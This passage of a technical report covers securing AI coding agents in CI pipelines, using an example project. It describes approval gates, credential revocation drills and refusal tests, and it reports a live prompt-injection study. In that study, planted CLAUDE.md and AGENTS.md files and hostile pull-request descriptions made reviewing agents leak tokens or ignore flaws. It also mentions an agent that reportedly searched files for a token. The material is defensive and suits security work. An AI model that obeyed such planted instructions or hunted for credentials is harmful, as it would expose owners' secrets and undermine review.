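If she is as attentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, she has a 13.6% chance of catching the harmful command. Nobody has measured the equivalent chance for a release, so call it q. A release decision also comes too late for some actions, such as deleting a database or leaking a key. If r is the share of harmful actions that do their damage before the release, then:

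chance of catching the action = (1 − r) × q

The table assumes that q is 40%. This is a guess, though people seem more willing to reject larger proposals. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents.

| Share of harm done before release (r) | 50 prompts | 2 release decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 40% |
| Half | 13.6% | 20% |
| Three quarters | 13.6% | 10% |

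On these assumptions, release decisions work better than prompts unless at least about two thirds of the harm happens before the release. Prompts do better than the table shows if an attack takes several commands. With three prompts, the reviewer would have a 35% chance of stopping the attack if each decision were independent, but the decisions probably aren't, because someone who approves the first command is likely to approve the next.

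The choice therefore depends on which credentials the agent can reach. On a laptop with a live cloud login, r may be high, as the PocketOS case suggests. harbourlog's agents hold no credentials that can publish or deploy, so almost all the harm they could do to users can happen only after a release. Taking credentials away from agents makes it safe to ask people for fewer approvals.

An automated approver can review small actions while people decide on releases. If the approver misses 11% of harmful commands and the release review misses 60% of those, about 7% of harmful commands get past both. This again assumes that their mistakes are independent and that the commands do no harm before the release.

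### The case for automatic approval

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human approval of merges as well. Agents would check each change and produce test results, security scans and an explanation of their reasoning. The paper calls anything beyond this "waste" for most commits, including bug fixes and small features. People would specify what they want and step in when an agent is unsure or the stakes are high.

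The attention figures support part of this argument. A tired reviewer who approves without comment may catch less than a good scanner, and the author has to wait for the approval. But the results for Anthropic's approver don't readily apply to code review. That approver resists manipulation partly because it never sees the files the agent reads, whereas a code reviewer has to read the code. An attacker's text could therefore mislead both the agent that writes a change and the agent that reviews it.

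Automated approval is also weaker when the right answer depends on context. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports on an independent test of 128 ambiguous requests about running software systems, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. The 89% success rate is consistent with this result because the commands in Anthropic's study were clearly dangerous.

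Many of the misses in that test were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without checking. Anthropic exempts these edits because people can review them later in version control. At harbourlog, such an edit could change the build script that runs at the next release, so automating the small approvals makes the review before a merge more important.

Both engineers at Manji's startup said that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, and that reading the diff alone "like a model would" added little. This suggests that agents can do much of the reading while a person tests the important claims and makes the decision. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

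Actions that are easy to undo arguably don't need gates. A maintainer can correct a wrong label or delete an unwanted branch in seconds, and asking her beforehand uses attention that she needs for releases. But some actions only look reversible. Deleting a comment doesn't take back a secret that people have already read, and removing the `agent-fix` label doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Withdrawing a release, as Cline did, doesn't help the people who have already installed it. A gate is safe to remove only if nothing irreversible can happen before somebody notices the mistake.

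### harbourlog's approval boundaries

Finally, the maintainers protect the main branch. Every change now needs a pull request and an approval from a code owner, new commits void that approval, and administrators cannot bypass the rule. CODEOWNERS lists the two maintainers for every file, so a review by the fix app doesn't count as that approval.

They also add themselves as reviewers of the `website` environment, prevent self-review, and stop administrators from bypassing the rules. The maintainer who merges a change starts the release run, so the other maintainer has to approve the website update. The `release` environment needs no reviewer because staged publishing already holds the packages. To limit interruptions, they let most website updates wait and approve the newest one when they publish the week's packages.

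One credentialed action used to follow a merge without further approval, and now none does. The rule on main also blocks direct pushes by the fix app, so an error in the write job can no longer put code on main. An approved change can still reach all thirteen actions if the maintainers are careless at each step.

GitHub treats the fix app as the author of its pull requests, so the maintainer who applied the `agent-fix` label could still approve the result. The two maintainers have agreed that whoever applies the label leaves the approval to the other. Both are administrators and can switch off any of these rules. An agent using their accounts could do the same, so they keep their administrator logins away from the agents on their computers. Because there are only two of them, a holiday can delay a release, even an urgent fix.

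In the table, "reviewed" means that one maintainer decides. "Second person" means that the person deciding neither requested nor made the change, or did not merge it.

| Action | Approval | How the project applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to an issue or add one of three harmless labels | Automatic | The write job checks the reply and the labels |
| Push a fix to a new branch and open a pull request | Automatic | The write job chooses the branch |
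| Test the fix agent's pull request | Automatic | The test workflow only reads code |
| Add packages to npm's queue after a merge | Automatic | Nobody can install them yet |
| Start the fix agent | Reviewed | A maintainer reads the issue's source text, then applies the label |
| Test a newcomer's pull request | Reviewed | GitHub's run approval |
| Merge a change to the library | Second person | Code-owner approval; by agreement for the fix agent's changes |
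| Change a workflow file, build script or CODEOWNERS | Second person | As above, after reading the whole file |
| Update the website | Second person | Environment reviewer, with self-review prevented |
| Publish the staged packages | Second person | npm's second factor; by agreement, the maintainer who did not merge last |
| Change a branch rule, environment or trusted publisher | Second person | By agreement only; no agent has administrator access |

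## Revoking access after a leak or a misbehaving agent

harbourlog's approvals protect its packages and website only while the right people hold the credentials. If a thief copies a maintainer's token, or an agent does damage with a token that the maintainers gave it, they have to remove that access quickly. They also have to do it in an order that doesn't let the intruder collect the replacements.

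### A leaked credential or a misbehaving agent

The owner of a leaked credential can't delete the thief's copy, and stopping the agent doesn't disable that copy. The owner therefore has to revoke the credential and then check what else was stored near it.

An agent can misuse a valid credential that hasn't leaked. In that case, ending the agent's session and disabling its trigger stops the harm. Replacing the token won't solve the problem, because an agent with the same permissions may read the same issue and repeat its actions. Before restarting the agent, the owner needs to find out what it read and which commands it ran, then narrow its permissions or change what can start it.

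Misbehaviour can also cause a leak. Comment and Control describes agents that posted their own keys in public comments. If an agent could read a credential and write anywhere outsiders can see, the owner should assume it has leaked. That means replacing every credential in the agent's row of the inventory, which is far fewer than the organisation owns. GitHub warns that revoking credentials across a whole enterprise can break automations that take months to restore.

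### The order of work

1. Stop the agent and every workflow that can obtain new tokens. On GitHub, this means cancelling running jobs and disabling Actions for the repository. Otherwise a job under the intruder's control can read each new secret as soon as somebody stores it.
2. Close the trust policies and suspend the apps. Someone with an identity token or an app's private key can otherwise replace any token the owner revokes.
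3. Revoke the live credentials, including sessions that haven't expired.
4. Replace the stored credentials, working from a clean computer.
5. Search for access that the intruder created, such as new keys, apps, collaborators, workflow files and trust-policy entries.
6. Withdraw any malicious packages, images or tags, and tell the people who may have installed them.
7. Restart one workflow at a time.

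The first four steps depend on each other, but step 6 can begin earlier. If a malicious package is already public, a second person should withdraw it while the first person stops the workflows. Someone has to check the registry again after step 5, since an intruder who still had access could have published another version.

Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that some of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects ran in their pipelines. The foundation's first response was to disable actions it had previously allowed, according to its *Trivy Security Incident* (2026).

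### Trivy, March 2026

Trivy's maintainers had already replaced credentials once, but the attacker kept access. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow and stole a privileged token. StepSecurity attributes the theft to an autonomous bot that used a `pull_request_target` workflow. The maintainers disclosed the incident on 1 March and began replacing credentials.

On 19 March the attacker published a malicious version of the scanner. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to code that stole secrets from any pipeline that ran it.

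The maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), says the earlier credential rotation "was not atomic" because they revoked the old credentials over a few days instead of all at once. It says the attacker could have used a credential that still worked to read the new ones, but doesn't show that this happened.

Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, gives a slightly different explanation. Its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the rotation was "not fully comprehensive" and left some credentials valid, whereas the account above says credentials were replaced in the wrong order. Both may be right. Either way, the attacker could still publish 18 days after the disclosure.

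The second attempt at containment was incomplete too. Aqua reports that the team contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but the advisory records malicious tags until about 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker used separately stolen credentials to upload two malicious images to Docker Hub, a registry for container images. The attacker also made internal Aqua repositories public. Vectra AI, a security company, cites later research that found a previously unsuspected service account active in 43 repositories that day. Aqua then locked down every automated action, service account and token in its open-source organisation.

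Withdrawing the malicious versions also took more than deleting them. GitHub had come to treat the redirected tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers couldn't reuse the deleted tags' names and had to issue new tags. The advisory warns that copies of the malicious code may remain in intermediate caches. Users whose pipelines had run it had to replace their own secrets, and some apparently didn't. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*, the security company Wiz named the Trivy compromise as one source of the stolen tokens in a campaign it had tracked since mid-September.

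Grafana Labs had a similar problem after the TanStack attack in May. Its staff quickly replaced many workflow tokens but missed one, and the attackers used it to enter the company's repositories, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). The token belonged to a workflow that staff had judged unaffected.

The same article traces a breach at GitHub to one stolen login. A developer of Nx Console, an editor extension, had GitHub credentials stolen in the TanStack attack. An attacker then published a malicious version of the extension, a GitHub employee installed it, and the attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's private repositories. The Nx Console maintainers advised people who had installed it to replace every credential reachable from the affected machine. Replacing them all is safer when nobody can establish exactly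 what an intruder read.

### Who can revoke each credential

The GitHub entries below come mainly from GitHub's credential reference. The cloud entry describes AWS. The vendor's account page is normally the place to start when revoking model keys, though GitGuardian's *Seal the Leak* (2025) says its platform can also revoke OpenAI keys immediately.

| Credential | Who can revoke it | When access ends | What may keep working | How to confirm it is dead |
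|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal token | Its user, or anyone who has the token's value | On revocation; bulk deletion runs in batches | The user's other tokens and SSH keys | A request for private data with the old token fails |
| App token | The app's owner; the account that installed the app, by suspending or uninstalling it | On revocation or suspension, or after an hour | The app's private key | The old token fails, and the settings show the app as suspended |
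| Job token | Nobody | When the job ends | Cloud sessions and app tokens that the job obtained | No job is running and Actions is disabled |
| Cloud key or session | An administrator of the cloud account | Policy changes can take a few minutes | Sessions created with a deleted key; new sessions under an open trust policy | An action that used to work now fails, and the cloud log shows no later successes |
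| npm publish token | Its owner | On revocation, once a test confirms it | Trusted publishers, other tokens and versions already uploaded | npm rejects the old token |
| Model key | An administrator of the vendor account | Depends on the vendor | The agent's own login, including its refresh token | A small model call fails, and no new usage appears |

An organisation owner can revoke the access that a member's fine-grained personal token has to the organisation, but SSH keys created with that token keep working. The token can also still read the organisation's public resources, so testing it on a public repository would wrongly suggest that the revocation had failed.

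To confirm that a token has been revoked, a maintainer can send a request with it and check that the provider rejects it. This is stronger evidence than the provider's list of active tokens, which may be incomplete, as Cline discovered. GitHub doesn't reveal stored secrets, so she can keep a copy of the old token in a password manager until the test is finished. Without a copy, she has to identify the token by its name or number in the provider's records and watch for later use.

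On GitHub, either an app's owner or the account that installed it can suspend the app, but only the side that suspended it can lift the suspension. The owner's side uses an interface that accepts the app's private key, so a thief with that key could lift the owner's suspension. harbourlog's maintainers control both sides and should suspend the app from the installing account, on the page that lists installed apps.

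### Why a cloud session outlasts its key

When a job or a person assumes an AWS role, the session gets its own temporary credential, and AWS doesn't check the role's trust policy again. Deleting the key used to start the session, or removing the key's owner from the trust policy, therefore prevents new sessions but doesn't end the current one.

AWS can't cancel the temporary credentials for such a session, but it checks what they permit each time somebody uses them. An administrator can therefore remove all of a stolen credential's permissions before it expires. AWS's documentation seems to disagree about whether temporary credentials can be revoked, but the difference is mostly one of wording. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that they "cannot be revoked", while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that they can.

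The usual tool for this is a rule that rejects every session issued before a set time. An administrator opens the role in the AWS console and chooses "Revoke active sessions", and AWS adds a policy to the role. Without AWS's syntax, it reads:

```
deny   every action on every resource
if     the session was issued before 10:15:30
```

Suppose an intruder opens a one-hour session at 10:00. A maintainer deletes the stolen key at 10:05 and corrects the trust policy at 10:10, but the session would still work until 11:00. At 10:15 she revokes the active sessions, and AWS starts refusing requests from any session issued before a cut-off time, including the intruder's. AWS sets the cut-off about 30 seconds ahead to cover sessions issued while the rule is spreading through its systems.

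AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains the limits of this rule. It doesn't affect sessions issued after the cut-off, so an intruder who can still satisfy the trust policy can assume the role again. It also doesn't affect stored keys, because requests made with them carry no issue time. If the intruder used the session to assume a second role, that role needs its own rule.

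The rule also ends every legitimate session in the role. For harbourlog, that interrupts at most one website update. A company with hundreds of people in one role may prefer the narrower method that the AWS security blog recommends, which blocks a session by the identity of the person or program that opened it. This works only if the company can identify the right session from its logs.

Explicitly denying access is more reliable than removing permissions from the role, because some AWS resources, such as file stores, have their own policies that can still grant the session access.

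### wfx-loot, November 2026

In a campaign that began on 10 November 2026, an attacker used stolen GitHub credentials to gain access that didn't depend on those credentials. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot and counted 4,837 compromised accounts, which had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories (Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*). These requests showed the attacker which repositories each stolen credential could write to. More than 10,000 of the requests went to repositories that the account's owner could change but didn't own.

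The attacker then added a script to some of the repositories, usually by changing an existing workflow. When the script ran, it collected the secrets and cloud credentials that the job could access.

| What researchers counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories with a test pull request | 61,764 | Aikido |
| Public repositories with a malicious commit | 8,093 | SafeDep |
| Repositories where the script ran | More than 1,800 | Aikido |

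SafeDep's figure, reported in iXBT's *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), covers only the main branches of public projects and includes commits whose script never ran. Aikido's count of confirmed runs rose as its investigation continued, from 1,806 to 1,835 in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* and about 1,970 in Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. None of these figures shows how many private repositories the attacker reached.

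The attacker often reversed the change within about a minute, then deleted the workflow run and its logs. Sometimes the only trace was a missing number in the run history. So an owner who finds no malicious code today can't conclude that none ran.

Replacing every stolen secret wouldn't have removed all the access that the attacker had created:

- New AWS keys belonged to the attacker from the start, so they weren't on any list of stolen credentials.
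- A rewritten AWS trust policy let any AWS account enter the role. The attacker could open a new session at any time, and a rule based on issue times would not reject it.
- New federated credentials in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, let workflows in the compromised repository sign in without a stored secret.

Each of these needs its own repair. On AWS, the owner has to delete the unknown keys, restore the trust policy and then reject the older sessions. For Azure, Graphlattice (2026) recommends deleting the federated credential and then revoking the tokens already issued through it. Somebody has to repeat the search in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

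The cloud provider's logs are useful because deleting a GitHub run doesn't delete them. In the earlier campaign Wiz calls Gheist, which used tokens from the Trivy compromise, AWS's logs still showed jobs from the attacker's branches assuming cloud roles. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) advises searching those logs for the branch names and replacing every repository, organisation and environment secret available to an affected repository.

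GitHub's hold on suspicious runs stopped every public Gheist run that Wiz examined, but the hold doesn't cover private repositories. It evidently didn't stop the wfx-loot script in the public repositories where Aikido confirmed that the script ran.

Accounts hit by GhostAction, an October campaign, were about 1,000 times more likely than others to be hit by a later campaign, wfx-loot, according to iXBT. In more than 100 repositories, wfx-loot used workflow files that GhostAction had planted and nobody had removed. Aikido thinks different attackers probably ran the two campaigns, so an incomplete clean-up can help someone other than the original intruder.

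Some of the stolen tokens were also easy to overlook. StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued them to the hosting company Fly.io's app so that the app could act for its users. Deleting only personal tokens would have left these active. Users also had to revoke the app's authorisation, which cancels the tokens issued under it, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*.

### GitHub's revocation tools

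GitHub made it easier during 2026 to revoke many credentials at once:

- In February, GitHub (2026) gave enterprise owners a count of the credentials authorised through single sign-on, the company login that controls access to its resources. They could also lock out everyone except themselves or revoke those authorisations in bulk.
- In March, GitHub (2026) extended an interface through which anyone who finds a leaked token can have it revoked. It now accepts the tokens that apps use to act for a person, as well as personal tokens. The finder doesn't need to log in or own the token.
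- In June, GitHub (2026) let enterprise owners act against a single user. It also gave individual members a page where they can revoke all their own credentials in one action.
- In August, owners gained the ability to revoke one type of credential and leave the others working, and organisations received the same controls as enterprises (GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026)).

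The self-service page is probably the most useful of these for a maintainer with a stolen laptop, because she doesn't have to remember every token she has created. The bulk tools are less useful for pipeline agents because, according to GitHub, they don't affect app installation tokens, deploy keys or job tokens, which these agents usually hold.

Revoking a token's single sign-on authorisation leaves the token valid, so it can still reach resources outside the protected organisations. Deleting the token is more thorough, but enterprise owners can delete members' credentials only if the enterprise manages their accounts. Deletion runs in batches and may remove replacement tokens created before it finishes, so staff should wait until it is complete before creating new credentials.

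harbourlog has no enterprise account or single sign-on. Its maintainers can use the self-service page and the interface for leaked tokens, but they have to suspend apps and disable Actions themselves.

### A timed drill at harbourlog

The two maintainers rehearse their response to the theft of everything on one maintainer's laptop. She responds from a clean computer, and her colleague plays the intruder. Before the timer starts, he uses her cloud login, without telling her, to add an entry to the deployment role's trust policy that lets a second AWS account he owns assume the role.

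She works from a list of credentials:

| Credential | How she revokes it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Job tokens | Cancels running jobs and disables Actions | 2 |
| App tokens | Suspends both apps from the installed-apps page | 3 |
| Her GitHub tokens and SSH keys | Revokes them all from her account settings | 3 |
| Sessions in the deployment role | Chooses "Revoke active sessions" | 2 |
| Her cloud key and its sessions | Deletes the key and denies its older sessions | 5 |
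| Her npm login session and tokens | Ends the session and revokes the tokens | 4 |
| Model key | Creates a new key and deletes the old one | 2 |
| Private keys of both apps | Creates new keys and deletes the old ones | 4 |
| Total | | 25 |

She spends ten more minutes testing the old credentials, and every service rejects them. Her colleague then assumes the deployment role from his second AWS account and replaces a test page on the website. AWS issued his session after her cut-off, so the rule that rejects older sessions doesn't apply to it.

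She had skipped the trust policy because GitHub Actions was disabled, so no job could request an identity token. But the policy no longer admitted only GitHub jobs, so disabling Actions wasn't enough. The policy also wasn't on her list, because a trust policy isn't a credential.

At the start of the drill, the intruder could complete only one of harbourlog's thirteen credentialed actions by himself, the website update. Staged publishing prevented him from completing the other twelve alone. After 25 minutes of revocation, he could still update the website. Restoring the trust policy from a saved copy took another three minutes, and revoking the role's sessions again took two. His next attempt failed, leaving him unable to complete any of the thirteen actions by himself.

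The maintainers move the trust policy near the top of the list, directly after disabling Actions. They add npm's trusted publishers next to it, because an unexpected entry there could also let an intruder back in. They keep copies of both outside GitHub, where an intruder with a GitHub token can't change them.

Before restarting anything, maintainers compare the workflow files, installed apps, deploy keys and branch rules with the inventory. They also check the files that configure coding agents. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attacker who used a previously compromised account to plant such files in a Microsoft repository. The files ran code that stole credentials when a developer opened the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI or another tool. A maintainer who opened an infected repository to inspect it could lose her new credentials, so she should read the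 files on GitHub's website first.

They turn the test workflow back on first, because it only reads code. The agents follow, and the release workflow comes last.

In a second drill, a fix agent keeps opening unwanted pull requests, with no sign that anyone has copied its credentials. She cancels its run, disables the fix workflow and suspends the fix app in four minutes. Triage and releases continue because the fix agent has its own app. She saves the run's log before changing anything else, and leaves the fix workflow off until she has found the text the agent was following.

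## Testing whether the limits hold

harbourlog's first revocation drill failed because of a trust policy that was on nobody's list. The project's other limits could fail in a similar way. According to the graph, neither agent can push to main or publish a package, but the maintainers drew it from settings they believe they have made. To find out whether a limit works, somebody has to attempt the forbidden action and see what stops it.

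### Attempting the forbidden action

A refusal test uses the agent's real identity to attempt an action the agent shouldn't be able to take, and checks that the platform rejects it. The maintainers run most of their tests in a disposable copy of the repository with the same workflows, environments and branch rules. They install both agents' apps there, so the test tokens have the same permissions as the real ones.

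Each test has four steps:

1. Perform a permitted version of the action, such as a push to an ordinary branch, to show that the test itself works.
2. Attempt the forbidden version with the same identity.
3. Read the error message and check that the refusal came from the intended control.
4. Check that the branch, package or website has not changed.

The first and third steps guard against refusals that happen for the wrong reason. A push to main may fail only because the token has expired. npm and AWS check which repository a job comes from, so they would reject every job from the disposable copy even if the environment rule were missing. The copy therefore needs its own test package and AWS role, configured like the real ones except for the repository they name.

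A script should make the attempt, because a model might decline to. If the maintainers asked the fix agent to push to main and it declined, they still wouldn't know whether its token allowed the push. The script simulates the worst case, in which the agent does everything its credentials permit.

The maintainers can also use a script to check which secrets the agent's container holds. They store dummy secrets with recognisable values in the disposable repository, then run the script in the agent's place to search everything it can read for those values.

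The copy may differ from the original, so some tests should run in the real repository, but only those where an unexpected success does no harm. For example, a job without the `release` environment can safely try to stage a real package, because a maintainer can still reject it, but trying to publish one directly isn't safe.

### Decoys, unused permissions and logs

Refusal tests cover only the actions that somebody thought to try. A decoy credential can reveal others. It is a valid key that grants no permissions and sets off an alarm when used. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so an alarm usually means that a person or program has found and tried it. Decoys suit cases like PocketOS, where an agent reportedly searched unrelated files for a token.

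The maintainers put a different decoy key on each laptop and another in the agents' containers. Each key belongs to a separate AWS user with no permissions, so an alarm shows where the key was taken from. They keep decoys out of the repository because it is public, and strangers' scanners would set off the alarm. They also use each decoy once to check that the alarm works.

A decoy key gives no warning if an agent reads it without using it, or if a firewall blocks the attempt to use it. harbourlog's agents can contact only GitHub and the package registry, so the decoy in their containers would raise an alarm only if it leaked and somebody tried it elsewhere. An attempt from inside a container could be detected only in the firewall's log.

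The maintainers also compare what each credential permits with what it has done:

unused permissions = permissions granted − permissions used

AWS records when a role last used each service. For the GitHub apps, the maintainers list the requests that each write job makes. They then create test tokens that each lack one permission and see which requests fail. They find that the triage app doesn't need permission to read code, because the agent now reads code with a separate token. They therefore remove that permission from the app.

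The fix app only pushes branches and opens pull requests, but its permissions also let it merge pull requests and create releases. GitHub doesn't offer a narrower permission, so the branch rule has to prevent the merges.

This comparison can understate or overstate what an agent needs. A rare but necessary action may not occur during the period studied, and anything a hijacked agent did counts as use. The maintainers therefore check the result against what each task requires.

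Each boundary should log every request it refuses or allows, with the run, commit, identity and requested action. GitHub Agentic Workflows records much of this for the agents. Because the wfx-loot attacker deleted workflow runs and their logs, the maintainers copy GitHub's logs every night to storage that no workflow can change.

These results describe one version of the project, so the maintainers repeat the inventory, the graph search and the affected tests whenever somebody changes a workflow, an agent's tools, an app's permissions or a trust policy. They also do so when they update an agent, because a new version may load instructions from new places.

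### Hostile text in live pipelines

Refusal tests show only what an agent's credentials allow. GitInject, a test program by Isbarov and colleagues, uses real GitHub workflows to measure how readily a model will follow a stranger's instructions. For each run, it creates a new repository, adds the workflow and its secrets, and submits a pull request, issue or comment containing the attack. When the job finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository.

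Where possible, the researchers determined whether an attack had succeeded by checking the state of the repository, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, because hostile text cannot influence that check. When an attack tried to make a reviewing agent overlook a flaw, another model judged the review and the researchers checked each verdict by hand.

The team tested eleven attack scenarios on five workflows, using agents from four providers, and ran each attack five times with each model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. On GitHub, the five runs always had the same result.

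| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Models that followed a hostile instruction file | Models that resisted one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 3 of 7 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 |
| Codex | 5 of 5 | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 |
| Gemini CLI | 5 of 8 | 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro Preview | None |
| Cline | 2 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

A project's owner uses the instruction files in the table (CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md) to tell coding agents how to work on the code. When an agent reviews a pull request, the runner's copy of the project includes any instruction file the contributor has added. The agent's software loads that file as if the owner had written it, before the model reads the change. A stranger can therefore give instructions to the agent reviewing their code before anyone merges it.

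Some of these files led the agent to reveal a credential, while others affected only its judgement. In one test, the pull request contained a security module with a subtle flaw, and its instruction file told the reviewer to leave such matters to another team. Claude's review mentioned the flaw only when the file was absent.

The researchers also put the same instructions in the pull request's description. Among the seven models that followed a hostile file, the file worked and the description failed in 10 of 14 comparisons. In a smaller test with Sonnet 4.5, rewording made no difference. All ten new versions of each file worked, and all ten versions of each description failed.

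Two of the file attacks also succeeded in every run when the team tried them with Claude Code on GitLab and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, an attack using only a description stole a token in all five runs.

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the files, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model tested, did not. Isbarov and colleagues warn defenders not to assume that the next model will solve the problem. All nine models were older than GPT-6 Astra.

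### Altered settings, exclusions and small samples

The team changed one setting in the vendors' GitHub workflows. Google's example starts on `pull_request`, but the tests used `pull_request_target` so that jobs started from forks would receive the repository's secrets. Google documents this option with a security warning. The finding that Gemini's model key can be stolen therefore applies only to projects that also use `pull_request_target`.

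The Claude and Codex review workflows kept the `pull_request` trigger. They need a model key, and the paper doesn't explain how they would get one when a pull request from an outsider's fork starts the job. A project should check whether outsiders' pull requests can start its agent before assuming that these results apply.

The researchers wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so the results don't cover GitLab's own Duo agent. They did not test Jenkins, Bitbucket or self-hosted runners.

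The study also excludes workflows that wait for a maintainer's approval. If she refuses, the agent never starts and every attack fails, but once she approves, the agent is as exposed as before. The study's scope therefore leaves out harbourlog's fix agent but includes its triage agent, which any stranger can start.

The result of testing an attack can depend on which account is used, as one discarded attack shows. A model had suggested hiding instructions in a failing test's error message, so that an agent repairing the build would move a release tag to unreviewed code. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. Testing only from the owner's account would have made this look like a serious flaw, even though outsiders could not exploit it.

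Five runs are also too few to show that a model is safe. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true success rate is about:

3.84 / (n + 3.84)

If an attack fails in all five test runs, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is still 43%. Getting that below 5% takes 73 failures in a row, and getting it below 1% takes 381. Even at a 1% success rate, a stranger who opened 100 issues would have a 63% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. A branch rule gives the same answer every time, so one valid refusal test is much stronger evidence about the rule than five clean runs are about a model.

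### What each countermeasure stops

Nine of the eleven scenarios arrive through pull requests. The team repeated these nine with different countermeasures in place, and also ran five ordinary review tasks to measure how much each countermeasure hinders normal work.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What remains or what it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
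| None | 9 | 5 | – |
| Stop checkout saving the job token | 6 | 5 | The model key remains exposed, and reviews can still be wrong |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | The agent can't do tasks that need a shell, and reviews can still be wrong |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 | Hostile descriptions still work, and the agent can't review documentation |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Outsiders get no automated review |
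| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Nothing merges automatically, but the agent can still leak secrets or mislead people |
| No saved token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 | A hostile description can still mislead the reviewer or run up a bill |
| All three of those, plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 | Outsiders get no automated review, and the agent can do fewer tasks |

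Every project should set `persist-credentials: false`, which stops checkout from saving the job token, because it takes one line and had no downside in these tests. For automated reviews of outsiders' code, Isbarov and colleagues recommend also applying the tool restriction and removing Markdown files.

The zeros apply only to this set of attacks. Accepting only trusted authors doesn't help if a hostile instruction file is already in the main branch. Removing Markdown files may miss newer kinds of instructions, since Gemini CLI also loads commands from TOML files and Claude Code's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The team did not test these.

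The billing attack worked against all four agents. A very long pull request makes the model read and write as much as possible at the owner's expense. With Opus 4.7, each pull request cost $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused, so 100 would cost up to $111. A workflow can reject pull requests over a set length before it calls the model, though this will also block some legitimate large changes.

harbourlog's pipeline agents don't read unmerged contributions, so a stranger's instruction file can't reach them. But the fix agent could propose such a file itself, and if a maintainer merged it, later runs would load it. The maintainers therefore make the write job reject changes to agent instruction files as well as workflow files.

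### Why simulators missed these attacks

Simulating tests takes fewer resources than creating live repositories. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with those of three programs that simulate an agent's tools: AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They used 69 channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a task. In live workflows, the attack succeeded in 14 channels and failed in the other 55.

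| Method | Successful attacks it detected (of 14) | Failed attacks it correctly called safe (of 55) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 47 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| Calling every attack safe | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

Overall agreement is the number of correct answers divided by 69. Because most of the attacks failed, a program that never raises an alarm scores almost 80%, as the last row shows. InjecAgent and ToolEmu never raised one. AgentDojo was the only one to detect any successful attacks, finding four of the 14, but it scored lower because it also raised eight false alarms.

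The misses came from details of the runner that the simulators don't reproduce. On a real runner, the checkout step may have saved a token to a file. That file doesn't exist in a simulator, so an agent that follows the hostile instruction finds nothing and the program records a failed attack. The false alarms happened because the simulation lacked the container and network limits that stopped those attacks in practice.

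The researchers stress that these benchmarks weren't designed for pipelines, and that a simulator with a realistic runner would do better. They also chose six of the ten attack tasks because those tasks depend on live runner state. This is good evidence that these simulators can miss pipeline attacks, but the miss rates may not apply to other sets of attacks. Simulations are still useful for trying many attacks quickly, as long as a live test confirms the results.

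### Official guidance in late 2026

Government guidance supports many of these checks, though it tends to describe goals rather than tests. The broadest document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote together. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May. *Careful adoption* recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, and regularly comparing the list of approved agents with those running.

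The agencies acknowledge that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real use. They say these gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". For threat modelling, they refer readers to OWASP, which publishes software security guides, including a 2025 list of the top ten risks for language-model applications and a 2026 list for agents. They caution that the 2025 list focuses on weaknesses in the model and may miss attacks unique to agents.

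The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agent identity. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and listed deployment pipelines as a possible case study.

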